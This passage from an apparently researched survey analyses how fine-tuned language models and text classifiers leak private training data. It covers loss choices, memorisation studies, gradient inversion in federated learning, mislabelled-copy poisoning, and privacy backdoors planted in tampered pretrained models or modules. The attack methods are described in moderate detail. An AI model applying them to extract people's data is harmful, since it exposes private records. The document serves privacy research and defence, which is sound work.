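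*Does fine-tuning GPT-3 with the OpenAI API leak personally-identifiable information?* (Sun, Zemour and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack on a model without such a block. The researchers used OpenAI's service to fine-tune GPT-3 on the Enron emails and seven folder names that Diera and colleagues had used with BERT. Each training email ended with a separator, and when the researchers left it out of their queries, the model wrote long passages instead of a folder name. In 1,800 passages, they found 256 names, amounts and other items from the training emails, about 4% of all such items in those emails. Only about one in 40 of the items the model wrote matched one in the training emails.

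They had already removed everything that the original GPT-3 wrote in an equal number of queries. This filtering doesn't rule out guessing, because a second batch from the original model would also contain names missing from its first batch. Some of the matches, such as "Jeffrey K. Skilling", Enron's former chief executive, were also public knowledge.

### Whether the loss covers the input

The design choice that matters most is which tokens the training loss covers. For a text x followed by its label y, the two options are:

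loss on everything: −log P(x) − log P(y | x)

loss on the label only: −log P(y | x)

For a 200-token email with a two-token label, about 99% of the predictions in the full loss are of the email's tokens. The full loss therefore trains a generative model of the inputs, like the label-last models in the membership tests, and the model is trained to predict every digit of a PIN in an email. The label-only loss gives the model the same objective as an ordinary classifier, although the model can still generate text.

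Developers may choose whether to train a model on the prompt as well as the answer without noticing. According to Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the library's fine-tuning tool computes the loss on the reply alone if the data consist of separate prompts and completions. If the data are conversations, the developer has to switch this on. In the forum thread *MedGemma finetuning*, a developer asks why an example notebook for a medical model trains on the prompt as well as the answer, and is told that the notebook follows the tool's default.

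In the main experiments of *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) used the full loss to train models to answer questions. With ordinary training data, they recovered 2.38% of the training questions almost word for word from a Qwen model with 14 billion weights.

An experiment by Schwarzschild and colleagues gives a reason to expect that models trained with a label-only loss memorise less of their input. They trained models to write a secret code in the reply and varied whether the input also contained it. A few repetitions could be enough for strong memorisation when the input omitted the code, but they found very little memorisation even after extensive repetition when the input contained it, because the model could copy the code instead of remembering it. Training a model to write only a label should reward storing a code from the input even less, but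 this is an extrapolation, because the reply always contained the code in this experiment.

### Personal data that occurs only in the input

Szep, Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, studied personal data that occurs in the input and plays no part in the answer. They used three datasets:

- about 30,000 synthetic financial documents in seven languages, which the model sorts into 52 classes, such as "audit report" or "loan application"
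- 2,553 German pathology reports, from which the model extracts five facts about a tumour
- 26,306 German hospital discharge summaries, for which the model writes a follow-up plan

They do not state whether the loss covered the inputs, and the Hugging Face tool they used allows either. With the discharge summaries, fine-tuning made the model much more confident about names in the input, which is easier to explain if the loss covered the input. But a model that had only learned the style of hospital letters might also predict names better. Without knowing what the loss covered, we can't tell from these results how much training data leaks when the loss covers only the label.

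The attacker gives the model the 50 tokens that precede a name in a training document and checks whether the name appears in the next 25 tokens. The table shows the results for the 52-class task, using greedy decoding and Llama 3.2 1B, a model with about one billion weights. (The rows below ordinary fine-tuning are attempts to reduce leakage.)

| Version of the model | Accuracy | Names recovered | Distinct names |
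|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 12.1% | 3,402 | 1,758 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 87.2% | 3,601 | 1,720 |
| Differential privacy, ε = 6 | 74.8% | 3,563 | 1,767 |
| Differential privacy, ε = 2 | 66.2% | 3,304 | 1,654 |
| Regularisation | 81.1% | 3,297 | 1,534 |
| Unlearning | 76.2% | 2,717 | 1,323 |
| Preference training | 79.2% | 2,616 | 1,167 |

Fine-tuning raised the number of recovered names by only 6%, and the number of distinct names fell slightly. Most of the recovered names must therefore come from somewhere other than fine-tuning. The documents are synthetic and contain stock values such as "John Doe", which any language model might guess. Other names may already appear in the 50 tokens the attacker supplies.

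Other kinds of data give somewhat stronger evidence of leakage. After fine-tuning, recovered email addresses rose from 2,176 to 2,695 and postal addresses from 577 to 990, while company names fell from 3,092 to 2,892. Across all types, the number of distinct items rose by less than 3%, from 5,162 to 5,302. Fine-tuning probably added some personal data to what the model would write, but reporting the 10,473 items recovered from the fine-tuned model without the 9,589 recovered from the original would greatly exaggerate the leak.

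The same problem affects a comparison between tasks. Szep and colleagues cite earlier research in which models memorised more when learning to generate text than when learning to classify it. In their own results, the classification task leaked the most names, followed by the follow-up plans and then the pathology reports. They conclude that the type of task has no direct effect on this kind of memorisation. But before any fine-tuning, the model with greedy decoding already recovered 3,402 names from the financial documents, one from the discharge summaries and none from the pathology reports. The ranking therefore reflects how guessable the names are and can't be used to isolate the effect of the task.

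### Larger models and the hospital records

Szep and colleagues compared models of different sizes on the discharge summaries only, so the results concern text generation and not classification. The table gives the number of names recovered by greedy decoding before and after fine-tuning. In the last two columns, the attacker also knows the first letter of the name.

| Model | Before | After | First letter known: before | First letter known: after |
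|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion weights | 1 | 1 | 25 | 91 |
| Llama, 3 billion | 6 | 6 | 40 | 57 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 13 | 8 | 83 | 48 |
| Gemma, 1 billion | 4 | 3 | 16 | 21 |
| Gemma, 4 billion | 12 | 19 | 38 | 24 |
| Gemma, 12 billion | 51 | 40 | 90 | 70 |
| Qwen, 1.7 billion | 3 | 7 | 15 | 47 |

Larger models revealed more names even before fine-tuning, probably because they are better at working out a name from the surrounding text. The original models can't have memorised these records, which were private and never left the hospital's systems. Szep and colleagues nevertheless take the result as a sign that scale increases memorisation.

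Fine-tuning had no consistent effect at the larger sizes, and the 8-billion- and 12-billion-parameter models produced fewer names afterwards on both measures. The largest increase, from 25 to 91 in the smallest Llama model, was partly due to chance. Four other training runs of that model gave between 29 and 36, and none of the five runs produced more distinct names than the original model's 15.

Szep and colleagues also tried stronger prompts. They told the model that it was doing "a data recovery task" and counted any name from the dataset that it wrote, even if the name belonged to a different document. The count for the fine-tuned 1-billion-parameter Llama model rose from 1,604 to 46,186. They infer that the plain attack greatly underestimates memorisation, but the original model produced 45,637 names with the same prompt, so nearly all of the increase came from names that the model could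 write before it was fine-tuned on the records.

### Why frequency predicted so little

Szep and colleagues also compared how often each name occurs in the discharge summaries with how often the fine-tuned model wrote it. In a linear fit, frequency accounted for less than 24% of the variation (R² = 0.237), and the model wrote a name about five more times for every 100 extra occurrences in the training data. They conclude that frequency is a poor predictor of memorisation, although the correlation is moderate, at about 0.49.

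Noor and colleagues found much steeper growth with repetition, but in their experiment the secrets were the training targets, and they chose how often each occurred. Every extra copy trained the model to write that secret after the same words. In the discharge summaries, a name is part of the input and may recur in a completely different sentence.

Frequent names in real records differ from rare ones in more than frequency. Many appear in letterheads, which have no bearing on the follow-up plan, and the model memorised these names only when Szep and colleagues raised the learning rate about tenfold. An experimenter who chooses how often each name appears can prevent such differences from hiding the effect of repetition.

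Counting successes by the looser measure probably weakened the link further, because that measure includes names the model would have written without fine-tuning. With the first letter known, the original model already wrote 9,638 names from the dataset, compared with 11,754 after fine-tuning. A fairer test would subtract the original model's count for each name before looking for an effect of frequency.

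### Attempts to reduce the leak

Besides differential privacy, Szep and colleagues tested three ways to reduce leakage. Unlearning trains the model after fine-tuning to give lower scores to selected personal data. Regularisation does something similar during fine-tuning. Preference training uses pairs of texts to teach the model to prefer the version with personal data masked.

On the 52-class task, differential privacy lowered accuracy by 12 to 21 percentage points and left the number of recovered names close to the original model's. We would expect this if most of the names were guesses, because limiting the influence of the training data doesn't prevent a model from guessing. Preference training and unlearning brought the count well below the original model's, so they must have suppressed names in general, including ones the model would have guessed. That makes the attack less productive,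 but it doesn't show that these methods removed what the model learned in fine-tuning.

The result for unlearning is also uncertain. In a separate breakdown by type of data, an unlearned model with almost the same accuracy (76.5%) reveals 4,031 names, more than a model with ordinary fine-tuning reveals. Szep and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy.

No method was best at every model size on the discharge summaries. With the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, differential privacy reduced the looser count from an average of 1,562 names to 327, while preference training only reduced it to 1,343. With the 8-billion-parameter model and the first letter known, preference training reduced the count from 7,564 to 43, while differential privacy only reduced it to 6,594. Both methods modestly lowered the quality of the follow-up plans. Regularisation increased leakage from the smaller model, which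 revealed 17 different names a total of 2,006 times, compared with one name once after ordinary fine-tuning.

### When the personal data is in the reply

A model reveals more personal data when fine-tuning trains it to write that data. Fine-tuning usually computes the loss only on the replies, so Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*, put invented personal data into the replies in medical and legal conversations. For example, the model might draft an email to a doctor that includes the patient's date of birth.

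The attacker knows a person's name and tries to recover their city, email address or date of birth. The attacker can see token probabilities and uses them to build a list of complete candidates. For cities and dates of birth, the attacker then takes each candidate's score after an opening about the target and subtracts its score after a general opening, such as "The date of birth is". This lowers the rank of answers that score highly for everyone.

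The next table shows how often the correct answer was among the top 50 candidates for Qwen2.5 7B on the medical data. In the redacted-record setting, the attacker has the original reply with the personal data removed.

| What the attacker knows | Personal data | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redacted record | Email address | 9.0% | 20.8% |
| Redacted record | City | 8.0% | 22.6% |
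| Redacted record | Date of birth | 0% | 2.6% |
| Name only | Email address | 7.9% | 15.9% |
| Name only | City | 11.1% | 15.7% |
| Name only | Date of birth | 0% | 0.2% |

These gains are much clearer than those in the 52-class task. They fit the idea that models memorise personal data more readily when trained to write it, but the two studies also used different attacks and training methods. Szep and colleagues trained small added matrices, while Furukawa and Oprea updated all the weights. A fair test would be to train the same classifier on the same planted secrets with each loss, but no one appears to have published one.

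The effect of fine-tuning rose with model size, the reverse of what Szep and colleagues found. Fine-tuning changed the share of email addresses among the top five candidates by −0.6 percentage points in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, +4.8 in the 7-billion model and +13.8 in the 14-billion model. Their finding that fine-tuning adds little in larger models therefore doesn't extend to data the model learns to write.

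Furukawa and Oprea also found no consistent link between the number of copies and recovery, even though the personal data was in the training target. They point out that every item had fewer than ten copies, while earlier studies went up to about 100, and that their attacker had to match the data to the right person. The copies were also in different conversations. Putting a secret in the reply is therefore not enough to make recovery rise steeply with the number of copies when there are only a few, in varied contexts.

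They also tested removing personal data before training, using Microsoft's Presidio software. It caught every email address but missed 38% of locations. Removing the data also made the model less useful, because the model sometimes wrote a placeholder where the user needed a real name or address. Only 64% of the medical replies that needed personal data were free of placeholders. A classifier that writes only labels wouldn't have this problem, so removing personal data from its inputs should harm its performance less, provided that the labels don't depend on the removed words.

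## Attackers who can influence or observe training

An attacker who can tamper with or observe a classifier's training can recover far more text than one who can only query the finished model. Some of the experiments below recovered whole training texts almost word for word, which no attack on an ordinary text classifier appears to have done. But these experiments are worst cases, and they show what someone can make a classifier reveal rather than how much an ordinary one leaks. *Machine Learning Models that Remember Too Much* (Song, Ristenpart and Shmatikov, 2017) compares this distinction to the one between a covert channel, which someone builds to smuggle information out of a system, and a side channel, which leaks information by accident.

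### Altered training code

Song and colleagues imagine a company that trains a classifier on private text using someone else's code. The code can't communicate with its author during training. Afterwards, the author can query the classifier but sees only hard labels.

The altered code adds artificial inputs to the training data and chooses their labels to encode pieces of the real texts. With two labels, "negative" can stand for 0 and "positive" for 1. The classifier learns these arbitrary labels along with its real task. The code's author knows how it generates the inputs, so they can submit the same ones later and read the bits back from the labels the classifier predicts.

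The researchers tried this on posts from 20 internet discussion groups, with one label per group, and on film reviews with two labels. Each word took 17 bits, so the first 100 words of a document took 1,700 bits. The table shows the results for a support vector machine, a type of linear classifier.

| Data | Artificial inputs | Documents stored | Decoded words that were in the original | Original words recovered | Change in accuracy (points) |
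|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion groups | 11,000 | 26 | 100% | 100% | −0.07 |
| Discussion groups | 33,000 | 79 | 99% | 99% | −0.63 |
| Film reviews | 24,000 | 14 | 90% | 94% | −0.31 |
| Film reviews | 75,000 | 44 | 89% | 93% | −1.08 |

Hard labels alone can therefore carry training text to an attacker. The discussion-group attack used 16 of the 20 labels, so each answer carried four bits, close to the maximum of 4.3 bits. At that rate, 11,000 answers carry 44,000 bits, about the size of the 26 documents.

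The classifiers in this experiment counted how often each word occurred and ignored word order, yet the decoded documents had their words in the right order. The classifiers can't have learned that order from the documents, so it must have come from the labels on the artificial inputs. The same queries to an ordinary classifier, trained without the altered code, would have produced gibberish.

In these tests, the attacker knew which words occurred in the training data. When the attacker used a public word list instead, about 94% of the words decoded from the discussion groups were correct, but accuracy fell by up to 2.5 points. On the film reviews, 87% of the decoded words were correct with 24,000 artificial inputs, and 49% with 36,000.

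Model size matters more here than in the membership tests on ordinary classifiers. In an experiment with face images, larger networks were no better at their real task but learned the artificial labels much more accurately. An attacker who can read the weights can extract even more data. Song and colleagues stored 70% of the discussion-group training set in the least significant bits of a classifier's weights with almost no effect on its accuracy.

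### Mislabelled copies in the training data

Many people can add examples to a training set without changing the code. *Truth Serum* examines how an attacker could use this access to expose someone else's example. The attacker needs to increase that example's influence, so that a classifier trained with it behaves differently from one trained without it. Adding correctly labeled copies of the example makes membership harder to detect, because the classifier becomes confident about it whether or not the original was in the data.

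An attacker can increase a training example's influence on a classifier by adding copies of it with a wrong label. Suppose the target is a sentence containing a PIN, labelled "banking", and the attacker adds copies labelled "weather". A classifier trained without the original learns to predict "weather". If the original is also in the training data, it pushes the classifier back towards "banking". With cross-entropy loss, the size of the original's gradient on the "banking" logit is one minus the probability the classifier assigns to "banking". At a probability of 0.99, the gradient is only 0.01. If the copies lower the probability to 0.02, the gradient rises to 0.98, which is 98 times as large.

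*Truth Serum* tested whether adding mislabelled copies of a picture to the training data makes it easier to tell if an image classifier trained on the original. For one picture of a ship, classifiers gave the correct label a probability of at least 99.98% whether or not they had trained on the picture. With 16 mislabelled copies in the data, the probability was between 0.4% and 28.5% if they had trained on the original and at most 2.4% if they had not. Across 250 pictures, a membership test that wrongly identified 0.1% of non-members as members detected 7% of members without the copies and 59% with eight copies of each picture. For the 5% of pictures that were originally hardest to detect, the detection rate rose from 0.1% to 43% with only four copies. An attacker who can add training data can therefore make membership detectable for examples that would otherwise be safe because they are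 typical.

The near-copies in the canary experiments on text classifiers also worked by preventing saturation, but they had different endings, so the classifier could fit them all by using the endings. It cannot tell exact copies with conflicting labels apart. This difference may explain why the studies seem to contradict each other. Elmahdy and colleagues got their best results with near-copies spread over 99 other labels, whereas in *Truth Serum*, giving the copies several different wrong labels made the attack less effective than adding no copies.

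Another experiment in the paper comes closer to extraction. The classifier predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and the attacker knows everything in a person's record except their gender. Without added data, the attack did worse than guessing gender from the rest of the record. When the attacker added 16 mislabelled copies of the record to the training data, eight for each gender, the share of women correctly identified rose from 1% to 30% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. This attack recovers a missing part of a training example from a classifier, but it only has to choose between two candidates. A four-digit PIN has 10,000 possible values, and *Truth Serum* tests longer secrets only on language models.

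Those models were small versions of GPT-2, and the secrets were six-digit numbers. The attacker added 64 copies of the words that came before the secret to the training data, each followed by a string of zeros. In a language model, the next token serves as the label, so a wrong ending works like a wrong label. The average exposure rose from 7.4 to 9.2 bits. When the attacker could also choose the words before the secret, it rose to 11.4 bits, and the median number of guesses needed to find the secret fell from 9,018 to 230. These figures don't measure how many guesses a text classifier would require.

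Limiting each example's influence weakens these attacks. When the researchers capped the loss of every example at 1, adding more than one mislabelled copy made the membership test less effective at low false-positive rates. However, the ordinary test without copies still worked well. Differential privacy limits influence more strictly, and its guarantee holds even when an attacker has chosen some of the data.

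### Why gradients contain the words

In federated learning, several organisations train one model together without pooling their data. Each organisation computes gradients on its own texts and sends them to a central server. These gradients can reveal far more about the texts than the labels that the finished classifier outputs.

Feng and Tramèr (2024), in *Privacy Backdoors*, explain the reason with a single unit of a network. The unit multiplies an input vector x by its weights w and adds a constant b, giving h = w·x + b. If g is the derivative of the loss with respect to h, then

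gradient for w = g × x

gradient for b = g

Dividing a neuron's weight gradient by its bias gradient gives its input x exactly. For example, if the gradients are (0.002, −0.005, 0.007) and 0.01, the input was (0.2, −0.5, 0.7). In a text model, the input vectors represent tokens, so an attacker who recovers them can look up the words.

The classifier's training objective gives little protection here. The loss depends only on the label, but in this simple case the gradient is the whole input, x, multiplied by the label's error, g. The gradient therefore contains the digits of a PIN even if they have no bearing on the label. A confident classifier has a smaller g, but dividing the gradient by g still gives the same x.

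Training then combines these gradients. A classifier trained on 10,000 texts in batches of 32 for ten passes receives about 3,130 updates, each averaged over a batch. The finished weights contain only the total of these updates, and many different sets of texts could produce nearly the same total. An attacker who can only query the classifier sees only the total's effect on the labels.

### Text recovered from shared gradients

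A batch's gradient is a sum over all its tokens, but that sum still restricts which tokens the batch could contain. *FEDSPY-LLM* (Meerza, Wang and Liu, 2026) describes an attacker who searches within this restriction for tokens that would produce the observed gradient, then works out their order. The restriction works as long as the batch has fewer tokens than each token's vector has entries. In BERT-base that number is 768, which a batch reaches at about 38 texts of 20 tokens each.

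The researchers attacked BERT classifiers that judged whether sentences were grammatical (the CoLA dataset) or whether film reviews were positive. The table shows how closely the recovered text matched the original, measured by single words and by pairs of consecutive words. Each score combines the share of recovered text that was correct with the share of the original that the attack recovered.

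| Texts per batch | CoLA: words | CoLA: pairs | Reviews: words | Reviews: pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.5% | 93.9% | 91.6% | 82.6% |
| 4 | 91.9% | 90.4% | 77.2% | 63.6% |
| 8 | 79.8% | 71.9% | 61.9% | 41.6% |
| 16 | 66.6% | 54.7% | 54.4% | 45.9% |
| 32 | 45.4% | 30.1% | 41.1% | 38.3% |
| 128 | 23.8% | 23.2% | 18.5% | 7.9% |

An older attack, DAGER, scored even higher on single texts, above 99% for both words and word pairs on both datasets. Gradients from small batches can therefore reveal a classifier's training text nearly verbatim, even if the text was never repeated.

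The word scores for large batches overstate how much text an attack recovers, because common words match by chance. On batches of eight reviews, one of the weakest older attacks scored 19.6% for words but 0.3% for word pairs. The examples from batches of four vary in quality. The new attack reproduced a 13-word CoLA sentence exactly, but it turned the actor's name "hugh grant" in a review into "hugh have granting".

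Training fewer weights reduced the leak. On batches of four CoLA sentences, a version of LoRA for federated learning lowered the word score from 92% to 73% and the pair score from 90% to 42%. Another method, which trains small added modules, lowered them to 50% and 31%. Meerza and colleagues assume that the server sees each participant's gradients separately. Secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that reveals only the sum of participants' gradients, would block the attack as they describe it.

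### Tampered pretrained models

An attacker who tampers with a pretrained model before a developer downloads it can keep the gradients of some training texts from mixing, so that individual texts survive in the finished weights. Feng and Tramèr do this by building units that respond to very few inputs. When a text activates one of these units, the resulting update writes the text into the unit's weights and switches the unit off, so later texts can't overwrite it.

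In one experiment, researchers tampered with BERT-base and then fine-tuned it on TREC-50, a collection of questions sorted into 50 types. They recovered questions from the final weights, such as "which two states enclose chesapeake bay?" Some of the published examples are nearly perfect, while others have stray tokens at the end.

The tampered model had a test accuracy of 78%, lower than that of an untampered model. The attack can also fail. The published results come only from runs in which fine-tuning didn't break down, and a unit doesn't switch off if the model happens to give the captured text the right label. This happens about one time in 50 with 50 labels, but would happen about half the time with two.

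This attack on BERT requires access to the model's weights. Feng and Tramèr also recovered a training image from a simple classifier using fewer than 10,000 queries, but they could submit any numbers as input. An ordinary text service accepts only text, and they did not demonstrate the query attack on a text classifier. Membership is easier to detect through queries, because the attacker can prepare a unit that responds only to one chosen example. Wen, Marchyok and colleagues (2024), in a separate paper also titled *Privacy Backdoors*, likewise use tampered models to make membership tests more precise, including on language models of the same general type as BERT.

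Tampering also weakens the common argument that loose privacy budgets are acceptable because real attacks fall far short of what differential privacy theoretically permits. In tests on image classifiers, Feng and Tramèr came close to the theoretical limit using only queries to the finished model. They conclude that budgets above about ε = 8 are unsafe when the pretrained model comes from an untrusted source.

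*From Efficiency to Leakage Privacy Backdoor in Federated Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to federated learning. A dishonest server gives participants a tampered add-on module in which each training text is meant to update a different unit, and only once. One test used AG News, which has four topics, and the targeted participant held 800 articles. The next table shows the share of articles recovered and their similarity in meaning to the originals, with a maximum similarity of 1. It gives results for plain gradient descent and for AdamW, which is more common for language models.

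| Model | Plain: recovered | Plain: similarity | AdamW: recovered | AdamW: similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 77% | 0.99 | 75% | 0.77 |
| GPT-2 | 67% | 0.99 | 74% | 0.78 |
| Qwen2, 1.5 billion weights | 71% | 1.00 | 73% | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 70% | 0.99 | 63% | 0.82 |

Training with AdamW gives attackers poorer copies of the training text, because AdamW's first update to a weight keeps the gradient's sign but loses nearly all information about its size. In a published example, most of the wording of an article recovered after AdamW training is intact, but "to" has become "onto" and stray symbols appear between words.

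The participant trained on each article only once, so this attack doesn't depend on repetition as ordinary extraction usually does. The attack also worked on larger models, recovering between 71% and 76% of the articles from versions of Qwen2 and Llama 3 with seven and eight billion weights. The attacker decides how much storage the module has, so the result doesn't indicate how much a model of that size would memorise on its own.

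Secure aggregation did not stop the attack. The server could send the other participants modules that barely changed during training, so the sum of the updates still revealed the target's update. The attack's module had almost no effect on GPT-2's accuracy, so participants would be unlikely to notice it from the model's performance. They could find it by inspecting the weights, because it contains many identical rows that an ordinary module would not have.
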